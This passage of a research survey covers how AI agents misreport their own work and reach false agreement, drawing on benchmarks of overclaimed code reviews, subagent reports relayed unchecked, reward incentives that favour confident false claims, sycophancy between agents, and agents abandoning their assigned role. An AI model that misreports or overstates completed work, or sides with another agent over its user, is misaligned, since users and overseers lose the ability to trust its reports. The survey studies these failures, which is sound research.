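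An agent that receives a report needs to know what share of success claims is false. The agents in tau2-bench completed 82% of the tasks, so if every successful run ended with a claim of success, only about 7% of such claims were false. Success claims are much less reliable where agents fail more often. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long cases in which they act as patient advocates. Of 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that had missed a required outcome.

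An orchestrator could ask another model to read the whole record before accepting an agent's claim. Advani tested five judge models, and they did little better than guessing. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the agent's closing message. The judges rated honest failures as less complete than false successes, apparently because they took confident wording as evidence.

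Those judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. They also had a harder task than the OverclaimBench judge, because in OverclaimBench software had already worked out which files the agent had read.

### Deciding that a search is complete

It is harder to tell whether an agent has searched enough, because there is often no fixed list to compare with its log. Smyth and colleagues cite Ko and colleagues (2026) on "illusory completion" in search agents, where work appears finished but isn't.

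*CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents in online stores designed to steer their choices. In failed runs, the agent often stopped after comparing only a few visible products. Agents often said they had searched enough in both failed and successful runs, so the statement was little help in telling the two apart. In all 50 of its failed runs on the hardest version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that met the stated requirements but wasn't the best available.

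Search agents can also stop too early. *DoGBench* (2026) reports that in an earlier benchmark, SeekBench, they answered before gathering enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

An agent's report that "I searched and found nothing better" may be literally true in such cases. To assess how much weight to give it, an orchestrator would need the number of pages the agent looked at and the total number there were.

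### Asking for a probability of success

An orchestrator could ask for a probability of success instead of accepting a report of "done". Kaddour and colleagues tested such forecasts on 100 difficult programming tasks. The forecasts came from a separate agent built on the same model as the agent that did the work, so the results show how a model judges work by a copy of itself.

| Model | Forecast for finished work | Actual success |
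| :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The forecasts were not much use for telling successes from failures either. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, forecasts made after seeing the finished code scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Forecasts made before the work began, from the task and the existing code alone, scored between 0.53 and 0.64. The earlier forecasts scored higher for all three models, but the difference was too small to be reliable with 100 tasks.

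Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures an agent that is predicting whether the code will work. In one task, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work began and named a specific technical detail that could go wrong. Another agent estimated 82% after seeing the finished code, but the code failed.

Agents' forecasts of success fell as they worked, but by about the same amount in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell to 17% three-quarters of the way through, but was 61% for the finished code. An orchestrator that asked at both points could have drawn opposite conclusions about the same job.

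Asking several models and trusting their agreement would not have helped. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### When an orchestrator passes the report on

Smyth and colleagues tested whether splitting a large job among subagents, which should make it easier to finish, also leads to more accurate reports. They gave the five OverclaimBench jobs to three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models. The prompt required the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the review in half of the 1,200 runs and prohibited them in the other half.

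| Result | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that were misleading | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |

Delegating to subagents produced better reviews and reduced misleading ones from 46% to about 31% of all runs. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent hardly ever admitted it. Delegation made such admissions rarer mainly among the Claude models, whose incomplete reviews were misleading 65% of the time without subagents and 88% with them. The GPT models' incomplete reviews were already misleading about 95% of the time without subagents.

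The experiment doesn't show that delegation makes an agent less honest about a gap of the same size. Reviews that are still incomplete after several subagents have worked on them may have smaller gaps, which are easier to overlook.

The orchestrator may also be unaware of the gap. Suppose a subagent skips ten files but reports that it read everything, and the orchestrator repeats this to the user. The orchestrator's context contains only the subagent's report, while the evidence against it is in the subagent's log. The benchmark combines the reading done by the orchestrator and its subagents, so these totals don't distinguish an orchestrator that hid a gap from one that unknowingly passed on a false claim.

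Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the document it published with the model, as stating that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In its summary of the model's behaviour, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also reports a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

In the shop, the subagent's "I ran all the tests" could become "The crash is fixed and all tests pass" in the orchestrator's message to the user. The second claim is stronger, but no one has checked anything in between. If the user asks whether the orchestrator is sure, it can cite the subagent's report, which is where the false claim came from.

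An orchestrator may be especially likely to believe its own subagents. In an experiment in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 resisted a false claim from a fellow agent but adopted the same claim when a subagent returned it as a result.

An orchestrator can check its subagents' reports. In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Fable 5 divided the payments service among six subagents and reported that it had rechecked every serious finding against the code. According to the log, the agents had together read every line, and the review caught all four planted defects. But rechecking findings would not have exposed a skipped file, because a subagent has no findings from a file it never opened.

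The user may struggle to catch what the orchestrator missed. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users about ways agents fail the people who delegate to them, including by misrepresenting their own work. The failures that participants rated most severe were also those they considered hardest to notice.

There is little direct evidence about reports that agents write for one another. The final reports in OverclaimBench and in the sample studied by Yang and colleagues were addressed to people. Yang and colleagues leave the reports that subagents send to orchestrators for future research. Agents might be either more or less careful when they write for other agents.

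*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) examines a working system in which agents announce their fixes to one another. It rechecked ten announcements against the code, and four failed the check. An agent that trusts one of the failed announcements may skip its own precautions because it believes a safeguard is already in place. The study describes this risk but did not measure how often it happens.

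## How can two agents agree and still mean different things?

A technical lead tells an engineer, "Go learn Torch before debugging it", and the engineer agrees. The lead means Torch, an old machine-learning library for the Lua programming language, because the client's code still uses it. The engineer spends the week preparing to work with PyTorch, its modern successor. Liu and colleagues use this example to show that two people can agree without any hesitation, contradiction or correction and still mean different things.

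The engineer's report at the end of the week could be honest. "I've learned Torch" is true as the engineer understands it, and a log of the week's work would support it. A checker who compared the report with the log would catch an agent that had skipped its tests, but would catch this mistake only by knowing which library the lead meant.

### Agreement as what each party would do

Liu and colleagues call false agreement an "illusion of alignment" and define it by what each participant would do after the conversation. Each participant has a public profile, such as a job title, and goals and assumptions that never come up. Together with the transcript, these determine the commitment the participant would make on each issue at stake.

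For two parties A and B, write *c*<sub>A</sub>(*k*) and *c*<sub>B</sub>(*k*) for their commitments on issue *k*. The set of hidden disagreements is then:

*M* = { *k* : *c*<sub>A</sub>(*k*) ≠ *c*<sub>B</sub>(*k*) }

The agreement is false if the conversation ends in apparent agreement and *M* contains at least one issue. In the example, one issue is which library to study, because the lead is committed to the Lua library and the engineer to PyTorch. In a larger group, a difference between any two members on one issue is enough.

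Under this definition, it doesn't matter if the lead and the engineer picture "debugging" a little differently, as long as they would do the same thing. Abbaschian similarly counts a difference in meaning as a misunderstanding only when it is large enough to affect what people do.

The definition also doesn't depend on which agent is right. If both agents had understood "Torch" as PyTorch, they would have agreed, but the client's code would still be broken.

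Comparing commitments also picks up hidden conflicts of preference. An engineer who knew which library the lead meant, but privately planned to rewrite the code in PyTorch, would also have a different commitment. Abbaschian would call that a disagreement rather than a misunderstanding. Comparing commitments alone doesn't distinguish the two, although they need different remedies. An explanation would help with a misunderstanding, but not with the private plan of an engineer who already understood.

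### Hidden disagreements in real meetings

Liu and colleagues look for these differences by comparing the participants' separate answers to multiple-choice questions. A question for the lead and the engineer might be which codebase the engineer should be able to work on next week. A language model writes the questions using only the transcript and the public profiles, which an outside observer could also see.

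In the study of real meetings, a model trained to write such questions found an average of 2.89 hidden disagreements per meeting. GPT-5.4, without this training, found 1.89, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B found 1.67. Together, the three models found 87 distinct disagreements, or almost five per meeting, and they may have missed others.

The participants' own confirmation is better evidence than a model's reading of the transcript. But a multiple-choice question can create a difference, because someone who had never thought about an issue may pick an option anyway and then treat it as a view they held all along. The count also doesn't show how many of the disagreements would have caused trouble, since colleagues might have noticed some of them first.

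### A benchmark with planted disagreements

No one has a complete list of the hidden disagreements in a real meeting, so Liu and colleagues also built a benchmark from artificial conversations. For each one, GPT-5.4 invented two participants and several disagreements between them, at least one about the meaning of a shared term. It then wrote a dialogue in which neither speaker could openly debate these disagreements. The test set contains 300 of these conversations.

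The model being tested reads the transcript and the public profiles, then writes questions. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, answers them as each participant, using that participant's private goals and assumptions.

Precision (*P*) is the share of the questions that expose a planted disagreement, leaving aside questions that expose a genuine but unplanned one. Recall (*R*) is the share of the planted disagreements that the questions expose. The F1 score combines the two:

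F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Suppose a conversation contains four planted disagreements and a model asks one question, which exposes one of them. Its precision is 100%, but its recall is 25% and its F1 is 40%.

| Model and task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.4, listing disagreements | 29.6% | 36.1% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4, writing questions | 44.7% | 57.7% | 49.5% |
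| GPT-5.4, writing questions with private context | 80.3% | 84.3% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, writing questions | 37.5% | 23.3% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, writing questions with private context | 81.8% | 72.3% | 75.8% |

GPT-5.4 scored 49.5%, the best of nine models without special training. The specially trained model scored 51.8%, but the difference is too small to call an improvement.

All nine models did better when they wrote questions than when they listed the disagreements directly, by an average of 13.5 points. One likely reason is that writing a good question takes less knowledge. A model only has to suspect that "Torch" could mean two things, and the answers then show which one each agent meant.

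When Qwen3-8B could also see the participants' private goals and assumptions, it scored far higher than GPT-5.4 did without them. Liu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is missing information rather than weak reasoning. That seems right, but the benchmark probably exaggerates how much private context would help. GPT-5.4 wrote each participant's assumptions together with the planted disagreements, so a model that sees both sets of assumptions has nearly been given the answers. In a real project, the one assumption that matters may be among thousands of irrelevant details.

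Because the generator planted false agreement in every artificial conversation, these conversations can't show how common it is or how often a model would raise a false alarm about two people who actually agree.

The planted disagreements are also weak evidence of which kinds of disagreement are most common, because the recipe required at least one in each conversation to be about what a term means. A sample of 60 conversations contained 240 planted disagreements, or four each, so the 24.2% that were about terms is about the lowest share the recipe allowed. The rest concerned matters such as standards, scope, procedure and unstated premises. Methods that looked for ambiguous words did much worse than question writing, which is better evidence that false agreement is more than ambiguous vocabulary.

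Another limitation is that the simulated participants answer from written profiles with definite assumptions, whereas a person may be undecided or remember the conversation differently. The participants resemble an orchestrator and a subagent in working from separate texts, but a single model wrote both sides of each conversation, so the benchmark doesn't show how two agents would talk to each other. The disagreements may also be easier to spot than intended. Two doctoral students rated how well the dialogues hid the disagreements at 2.45 out of 3, while a model judge rated them at 2.77.

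### How acceptance hides a mismatch

According to Clark and Brennan's theory of grounding, people in a conversation seek only understanding that seems good enough for their current purposes, which helps explain why the lead noticed nothing. The engineer's "OK" was enough for handing out a task in the meeting, but not for repairing the client's code a week later. If the engineer had answered, "I'll start with the PyTorch tutorials", the lead could have corrected the mistake immediately.

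People often give this stronger kind of evidence when a task demands it. Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, recorded ten groups of four people building a structure out of large Lego blocks. Three "directors" each had a picture of a different side of the structure, which they could not show to anyone else. The fourth person, the builder, had no picture but was the only one allowed to touch the blocks. In one exchange, a director asked for "the long" one. The builder said which block he took to be yellow, asked which one was green, and got an answer from another director before removing a block, which gave the others a chance to object at each step.

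The task ended when all three directors agreed that the structure matched their pictures, but a group succeeded only if it did match. Nine of the ten groups succeeded. They took about seven minutes on average and made about 190 utterances for 33 moves.

People correct one another often in ordinary conversation too. Abbaschian cites Dingemanse and colleagues (2015), who found that someone started a repair, such as asking what the speaker meant, about once every 1.4 minutes. He also cites Corti and Gillespie (2016), who found that people were less likely to start one when they knew they were talking to an artificial agent.

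Keysar and Henly (2002) found that speakers tend to overestimate how well their listeners understand them. Some false agreement is therefore normal among people, and an agent that sometimes overestimates another agent's understanding is not necessarily doing worse than a person would.

A listener can also accept something without saying so. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of Peter, who wrongly believes that France has a king and asks Mary how old the king is. If Mary answers "65", Peter will assume that she also believes there is a king. Linguists call what a sentence takes for granted a presupposition, and going along with it accommodation. Accommodation usually saves time. When a colleague says, "I have to pick up my daughter", most people accept that the colleague has a daughter and carry on.

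In the shop, the orchestrator told the subagent to "keep the interface we settled on". This presupposed that there had been a decision and that the subagent knew about it. The subagent had seen no such decision and should have asked, "Which interface?" By starting work instead, it tacitly accepted the presupposition, and the orchestrator got no sign that anything was wrong.

### Do models check what is shared?

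Early evidence suggested that language models rarely check for shared understanding. According to Lachenmaier and colleagues, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) compared dialogue written by models with human conversations. It found that the models were 77.5% less likely than humans to include acts of grounding, and often presumed common ground instead of building it.

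Lachenmaier and colleagues then tested whether three models from 2024 would reject false presuppositions. They asked questions in German about political parties, such as whether voters had discovered that the Christian Democrats wanted to replace the euro with a national currency. The party did not want this. GPT-4o accepted the presupposition in 41.4% of its answers, rejected it in 38.1%, and was unclear in the rest. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, accepted it in 64.1% and rejected it in 10.4%.

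Ignorance explains only part of this. The researchers also asked directly about each party's position, six times per fact. Even on facts GPT-4o got right all six times, it consistently rejected the false presupposition in only about 53% of cases. Newer models may well do better. But these questions were easier in one way than the subagent's task, because a model could check the false presupposition against what it already knew, while the subagent had no such knowledge about "the interface we settled on".

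In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied failures of grounding between models and their users. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers studying such failures look for visible signs of trouble in the conversation, but false agreement leaves none.

*Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) put language models in all four roles of a text version of the Lego task. In each turn, the three directors gave instructions, and the builder followed one of them or asked for clarification. Games lasted 20 turns, and many began with part of the structure already in place.

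A single GPT-4.1-mini builder that could see every side finished with 92.2% of the structure in place, about 62 percentage points more than at the start. When the same model played the builder and all three directors, and all four could see everything, the team finished with only 39.9%, a gain of about 10 points. When each director could see only one side, the team gained about 6 points.

The large drop came when the models had to instruct one another, before anyone had private information. But communication may not explain the whole drop, because the single builder also received a list of three correct moves at every step. The further drop from 10 points to 6 is within the margin of error, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that dividing the information made performance worse.

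The more useful result for false agreement concerns moves that the builder carried out but the director did not intend. VanderHoeven and colleagues measure how well an instruction conveys what the builder still needs to know:

|*S* ∩ *D*| / |*S* ∪ (*D* − *B*)|

*S* is everything the instruction can be taken to say, *D* is everything that follows from the director's private view, and *B* is what the board already shows. Vertical bars denote the number of facts in a set. If a director still has to convey a block's colour, size, position and layer but gives only the first three, the score is 3/4. If the wording also allows a wrong reading, *S* grows and the score falls further.

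They predicted that false or irrelevant instructions would usually make a move fail, while incomplete, padded or ambiguous ones would lead to moves that are legal but wrong. A failed move alerts everyone to a problem. After a legal but wrong move, the builder confirms what it has done, the game continues, and the director may not notice the mistake.

The results only partly matched the prediction. Ambiguity made almost no difference when a director gave two instructions in one turn. Inaccurate instructions caused more failed moves. GPT-5.4-mini, the stronger builder, turned more of these instructions into legal moves than GPT-4.1-mini did, but those moves were no more likely to be correct. A more capable listener may therefore hide a misunderstanding by doing something sensible with a bad instruction, where a weaker one would have failed visibly.

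The analysis of failures also counted a request for clarification as a failed move. Under that rule, a builder that asks what a director means gets a worse failure rate than one that guesses and makes a legal but wrong move. A developer who used that rate to choose between models could pick the one that checks the director's meaning less often.

### Matching words and matching answers

Agents often begin to use the same words as they talk, which can look like growing understanding. Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, simulated 7,500 discussions among two, three or five models. Each group read an online comment and proposed short labels for its main idea, as social scientists do when they sort interviews by theme. In each round, the models saw one-sentence summaries of the earlier discussion and could revise their labels.

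The labels became more alike. With one version of the instructions, the average overlap in wording in three-model groups rose from 0.69 after one round of discussion to 0.77 after four, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means identical text. The models' language also became more assertive, with more words like "clearly" and fewer like "might". Parfenova and colleagues note that this measures how confident the text sounds rather than how certain the model is.

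They also ask whether the models had reached a shared understanding or were copying one another's wording. To approximate each label's meaning, they converted it into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. In the larger groups, the labels came to occupy a simpler and more compact space. They interpret this as a narrowing of meaning.

But an embedding is calculated from the text alone. If two models both write "distrust of government", their labels have the same embedding, even if one model would apply the label to a complaint about taxes and the other would not. A better test would give both models the same new comments and ask each separately which ones the label fits. That would compare how the models use the label, just as a question about the codebase compares what the lead and the engineer would do about "Torch".

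The mathematics of communication also separates words from meaning. As Abbaschian explains, Claude Shannon measured how much uncertainty about a message remains once the signal arrives, a quantity written *H*(*X* | *Y*). For a text message that arrives intact, it is zero because the receiver knows exactly which words the sender chose, but the receiver can still interpret those words differently from the sender.

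Methods for tracking common ground can miss this too. Zhu and colleagues wrote rules for working out what each Lego group believed from its speech, gestures and moves. One rule was "saying is believing", and a belief counted as shared once at least two people had accepted it. Under such rules, the lead and the engineer would count as sharing a belief about Torch. When language models tried to infer these shared beliefs, their final lists overlapped with the rules' lists by only 0.14 to 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match. That is weak evidence that the models were wrong, because the rules did little better at predicting what the groups had built, with a final overlap of 0.37.

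Matching answers can mislead in the same way. The lead and the engineer would both say yes if someone asked whether the engineer should study Torch before starting.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, show that a team of agents can answer a question correctly while its shared notes contain errors the question doesn't test. They gave teams medical cases or disasters to handle and divided the facts among the agents. One agent also received misleading evidence, and the shared notes contained false statements. In one illustration, a team correctly answers a question about the north side of a disaster area but keeps a false claim about the east side in its notes, which a question about the east would expose.

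Across seven models and three settings, the teams answered 64.7% of the questions correctly, but they scored 43.1% for reconstructing an accurate shared record and identified the misleading agent in only 14.3% of cases. These percentages can't be compared exactly because they come from different kinds of test. For example, a team can sometimes guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question.

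Comparing scores within each test is more informative. Even when all the information was reliable, dividing it among several agents lowered the score for the shared record by about 34% relative to a system that had everything, but lowered the score for answering questions by only 7% in one setting and 12% in another. The agents had lost much information that the question didn't require. Such losses can matter later. When Wan and colleagues had models write broader treatment plans from records that still contained errors, 43% of the plans were inconsistent with plans based on the accurate record.

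The study compared a team's record with the truth, not one agent's understanding with another's. If every agent believes the same false claim about the east side, they are all wrong, but they do agree. An orchestrator that takes a correct answer as proof of a shared understanding would miss both this kind of shared error and false agreement.

### Proposals that turn into agreements

Even if two parties have a clear record of what they agreed, an agent may misread it later or lose the important part when it condenses the conversation into notes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in personal assistants in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*. In one of their scenarios, an assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches without asking. The user accepts in one version of the conversation and moves on without answering in the other. When a sales pitch arrives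 weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second.

They built 160 scenarios like this and placed them in histories of 18 conversations. An assistant scored a point only if it acted correctly in both versions, so one that always acted or always asked would score zero. Four small, fast models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.8-Flash, scored between 3% and 14% when given the full history. With software that condenses the history into stored memories, the best score was 23%.

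These scores don't show whether the assistants were too bold or too cautious. To find out, Chen and colleagues compared histories in which the assistant proposed an action and the user ignored the proposal with histories in which the assistant never proposed it. The user hadn't agreed to anything in either case, but when given the full history, the models were 23 to 44 percentage points more likely to carry out the action if they had proposed it earlier.

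An assistant can make the mistake permanent by saving it to memory. When Hermes and OpenJarvis, two complete personal assistants, stored a proposal that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user between 86% and 100% of the time. An assistant that later reads only the note cannot tell that the user never agreed. An orchestrator that condenses the history of a long job could similarly turn a subagent's suggestion into a settled decision, although the experiments covered only assistants and users.

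The models also did badly when given the full history, so condensing it is only part of the problem. In 71% of their errors in that condition, they had the evidence they needed but failed to act on it. In a separate test, the models received only a list of past proposals. Labelling each proposal as accepted or not raised Qwen's score from 9% to 34%, so Qwen was still wrong on most pairs even with explicit labels.

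Real conversations are also less clear than these scenarios. In WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, Chen and colleagues found that users gave no response to 24.3% of the assistant's proposals and accepted 41.3% only implicitly, for instance by carrying on as if the matter were settled. The assistants they tested treated implicit acceptance and silence much the same. Counting only an explicit "yes" as agreement would prevent the unauthorised actions, but it would also make assistants ask again about many things users thought they had already decided.

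## Why do agents claim more certainty and agreement than they have?

Training is the best-supported explanation. Experiments show that rewards can teach a model to make false claims, and OpenAI names this as a possible source of false reports by its own models. Agents also move towards one another's answers and sometimes take on a partner's role, although it is less clear why. Communication between agents can add to the problem, because a receiver can fill a gap in a message with its own assumption, and an agent can drop warnings when it shortens a report or passes it on.

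### Training that rewards a convincing report

Developers train most agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the higher-scoring ones. The grader may be a person, a program, or a reward model, which is trained to predict people's ratings.

Suppose two agents review the same code and find the same defects, and a grader sees only their final reports. One agent admits that it skipped 46 of the 221 files, and the other falsely claims that it read them all. The grader can't tell that the second report is false, so it will probably score that report higher. Over many tasks, this scoring makes admissions rarer, even without any intent to deceive.

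Catching some false claims may not be enough. Say that a report of complete work earns 1 point, an honest admission earns 0.6, and a false claim earns nothing if the grader catches it. If the grader catches a share *q* of false claims, lying pays better than admitting the gap whenever:

1 − *q* > 0.6

The grader would have to catch more than 40% of false claims before honesty paid better.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions or completed tasks when it hadn't. It explains that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders because apparent success earns a high reward. When training o3's successor, gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI set tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for admitting it.

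| Test | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, gpt-5-thinking |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The drop fits the explanation, but it doesn't show how much of it came from the new reward, because the two models differed in other ways and the tests resembled the new training tasks.

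Human ratings can push models the same way. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that raters were less likely to notice errors in more assertive answers, though the cause is unclear because better answers may also sound more assertive. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with a confident phrase 0.82, and statements with a hedge −1.86. Human raters also disliked hedges but had no preference for confident phrases. An agent trained on such ratings would do best to leave out its doubts, but not necessarily to claim certainty.

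*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models, which grade answers during training, on identical answers with different confidence scores attached. The reward models consistently favoured the higher score, even when it was attached to the worse of two answers. This is causal evidence that stated confidence affects grades, but it is only a likely explanation for why models trained on those grades overstate their confidence.

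OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that tests that count only right answers also favour overconfidence, because a model can score by guessing but not by saying "I don't know". On a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

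### Changing the reward, or beliefs about it

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, controlled the reward directly. In one of their tasks, a small model judged whether a Python function was correct. It earned *b* points for answering "correct", which nobody checked. It earned *r* points for answering "buggy", but only if it also gave an input on which the function failed. If such an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the honest answer to a buggy function earns *pr* on average and the false one earns *b*. Honesty should therefore survive when:

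*pr* / *b* > 1

One model's attempts succeeded 73.5% of the time. If both answers offered 1 point, it would earn more by calling every buggy function correct.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven settings, including code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest answer in at most 20% of the cases that called for it. No run above the threshold collapsed. In six of the settings, they also found a ratio low enough to make every run collapse.

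Checking also gave the model a chance to improve. In four runs on logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95 and checked answers, honesty first fell, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In four other runs, the honest answer earned a random payment that had the same average value at the start, and honesty collapsed in all four. When honesty collapsed on these puzzles, the researchers could still read the right answer from the model's internal activity, so ignorance doesn't explain the false claims.

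When the reward for finding bugs was too large, models made the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, two code models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. These experiments show that a reward can produce false claims, but the researchers deliberately didn't check answers of "correct", and commercial graders may reward claims quite differently.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied two versions of o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what the grader rewarded. They then gave the copies a coding task in which they had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and finishing the task.

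When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, the later version broke its promise 87% of the time, about as often as before it saw any documents. When they described a grader that rewarded honesty, it broke its promise 9% of the time. The earlier version's rates were 40% and 24%. The model's beliefs about the grader therefore changed its behaviour, and the effect was larger later in training. However, breaking a promise isn't quite the same as misreporting work, and neither version had the safety training that developers normally add.

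*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports something close to overclaiming that developed during training. A judge model scored the answers of the model being trained against a checklist. As training went on, the model being trained increasingly claimed to meet the checklist even when its answers lacked the required derivation or explanation, and the judge could still give those answers high scores.

It is unclear whether agents overstate certainty and agreement to win a grader's approval or out of habit. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay based on its author's experience, describes agents overselling their work, mostly on large or difficult tasks. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* calls these problems reflexes, because they persist even when the user plainly dislikes them. Training could produce either, but an orchestrator would need a different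 remedy for each. Telling a subagent that honest reports are welcome might work if it seeks approval, but would do little against a habit.

### Giving way to other agents

Models that learned to agree with people may also agree too readily with other agents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs, and reward models then learn to favour such answers too. The resulting excessive agreement is called sycophancy. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy between agents as putting harmony ahead of the agent's job in the discussion.

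Yao and colleagues had two models debate questions that only one of them had initially answered correctly. Pairs of Llama 3.3 70B failed to agree on the right answer in 86.4% of these debates on common-sense questions and 62.1% on academic ones. Some of those debates ended without agreement, so the figures overstate how often an agent gave up a correct answer.

They also used prompts to set how agreeable each agent was on an eight-level scale. Groups did worst when every debater was highly agreeable, and best when some were agreeable and others independent. This is causal evidence that too much agreeableness harms a discussion, but not that training made the agents agreeable.

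An agent may also change its answer just because it gets a second try. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) controlled for this with groups of ten copies of a small model. Over three rounds, the agents either saw one another's answers and reasoning or revised their own answers alone.

| Model and subject | Agreement: alone | Agreement: with peers | Accuracy: alone | Accuracy: with peers |
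| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 73.0% | 83.5% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, academic subjects | 81.7% | 90.1% | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 46.5% | 67.6% | 41.0% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, academic subjects | 64.0% | 79.6% | 47.7% | 45.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 55.2% | 42.3% | 48.3% | 20.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, academic subjects | 84.1% | 83.5% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

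Seeing other agents' answers made the Qwen and Llama groups agree more without making them more accurate. Seeing reasoning about unrelated problems did not have this effect, so the agents were responding to what their peers wrote and not just to a longer prompt. In mathematics, however, Ministral agents abandoned a right answer 70% of the time after seeing their peers' work, yet the group agreed less, which looks more like confusion than deference.

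Each agent saw its most confident peer's answer first and leaned towards it. One agent's overconfidence could spread through a group this way, but the study design can't separate the effect of high confidence from the effect of being seen first.

Neither study shows that agents converge because they were trained to please. An agent could also converge because it treats nine matching answers as evidence. That would be reasonable if the answers were independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

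### Taking on the partner's role

An agent can go from agreeing with its partner to speaking for it. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that was supposed to book a hotel room for a customer. It began to talk like the hotel's agent and proposed a package, which the real hotel agent accepted. This looked like an agreement between two parties, but nobody was representing the customer by then.

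Researchers studied echoing, in which an agent abandons its role, in more than 2,500 conversations. They paired 22 versions of a customer's agent with three versions of a seller's, for 66 configurations, and had the agents negotiate car sales, hotel bookings and supply contracts. In a further test, the agents played doctor and patient. The researchers used GPT-4o to label whether an agent had abandoned its role, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 91.1% of a sample of 150 conversations.

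Echoing rates in the negotiations ranged from 5% to 70% across the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o's rate also varied with the kind of negotiation, from 58% in car sales to 25% in hotel bookings and 17% in supply contracts. Models that reasoned before replying echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for the others. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high made almost no difference.

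Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training may be responsible for echoing. Developers train models mainly to assist people, so playing the customer may be unfamiliar. The customer's agent echoed more often than the seller's, which fits this explanation, but the study did not test the effect of training. They also suggest that the original instructions lose influence as a conversation grows. Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, but in GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, which rarely echoed, it began around turn 3 or 4.

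The paper did test different versions of the instructions. Telling the customer's agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's success helped only modestly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations under every version of the prompt. Requiring agents to state their role in each message worked better and reduced the rate to about 9%, which suggests that losing track of the role is part of the problem. But the role-statement test covered only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, so comparing the 9% with the average for all models would exaggerate the benefit.

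About 93% of all the conversations ended in a completed transaction, so a user who checked only whether the agent had booked a room would have missed the echoing. Echoing is more likely in long negotiations than in a single handoff like the shop's.

### Filling a gap without noticing

When a message leaves out a detail, a language model can assume the most usual reading and carry on, and what it writes next will tend to fit that reading. The missing detail doesn't produce an error, as a missing file normally would in a program. In the shop, the subagent took "interface" in a common programming sense and found nothing in the code to contradict it, so it had no reason to state less than 90% confidence.

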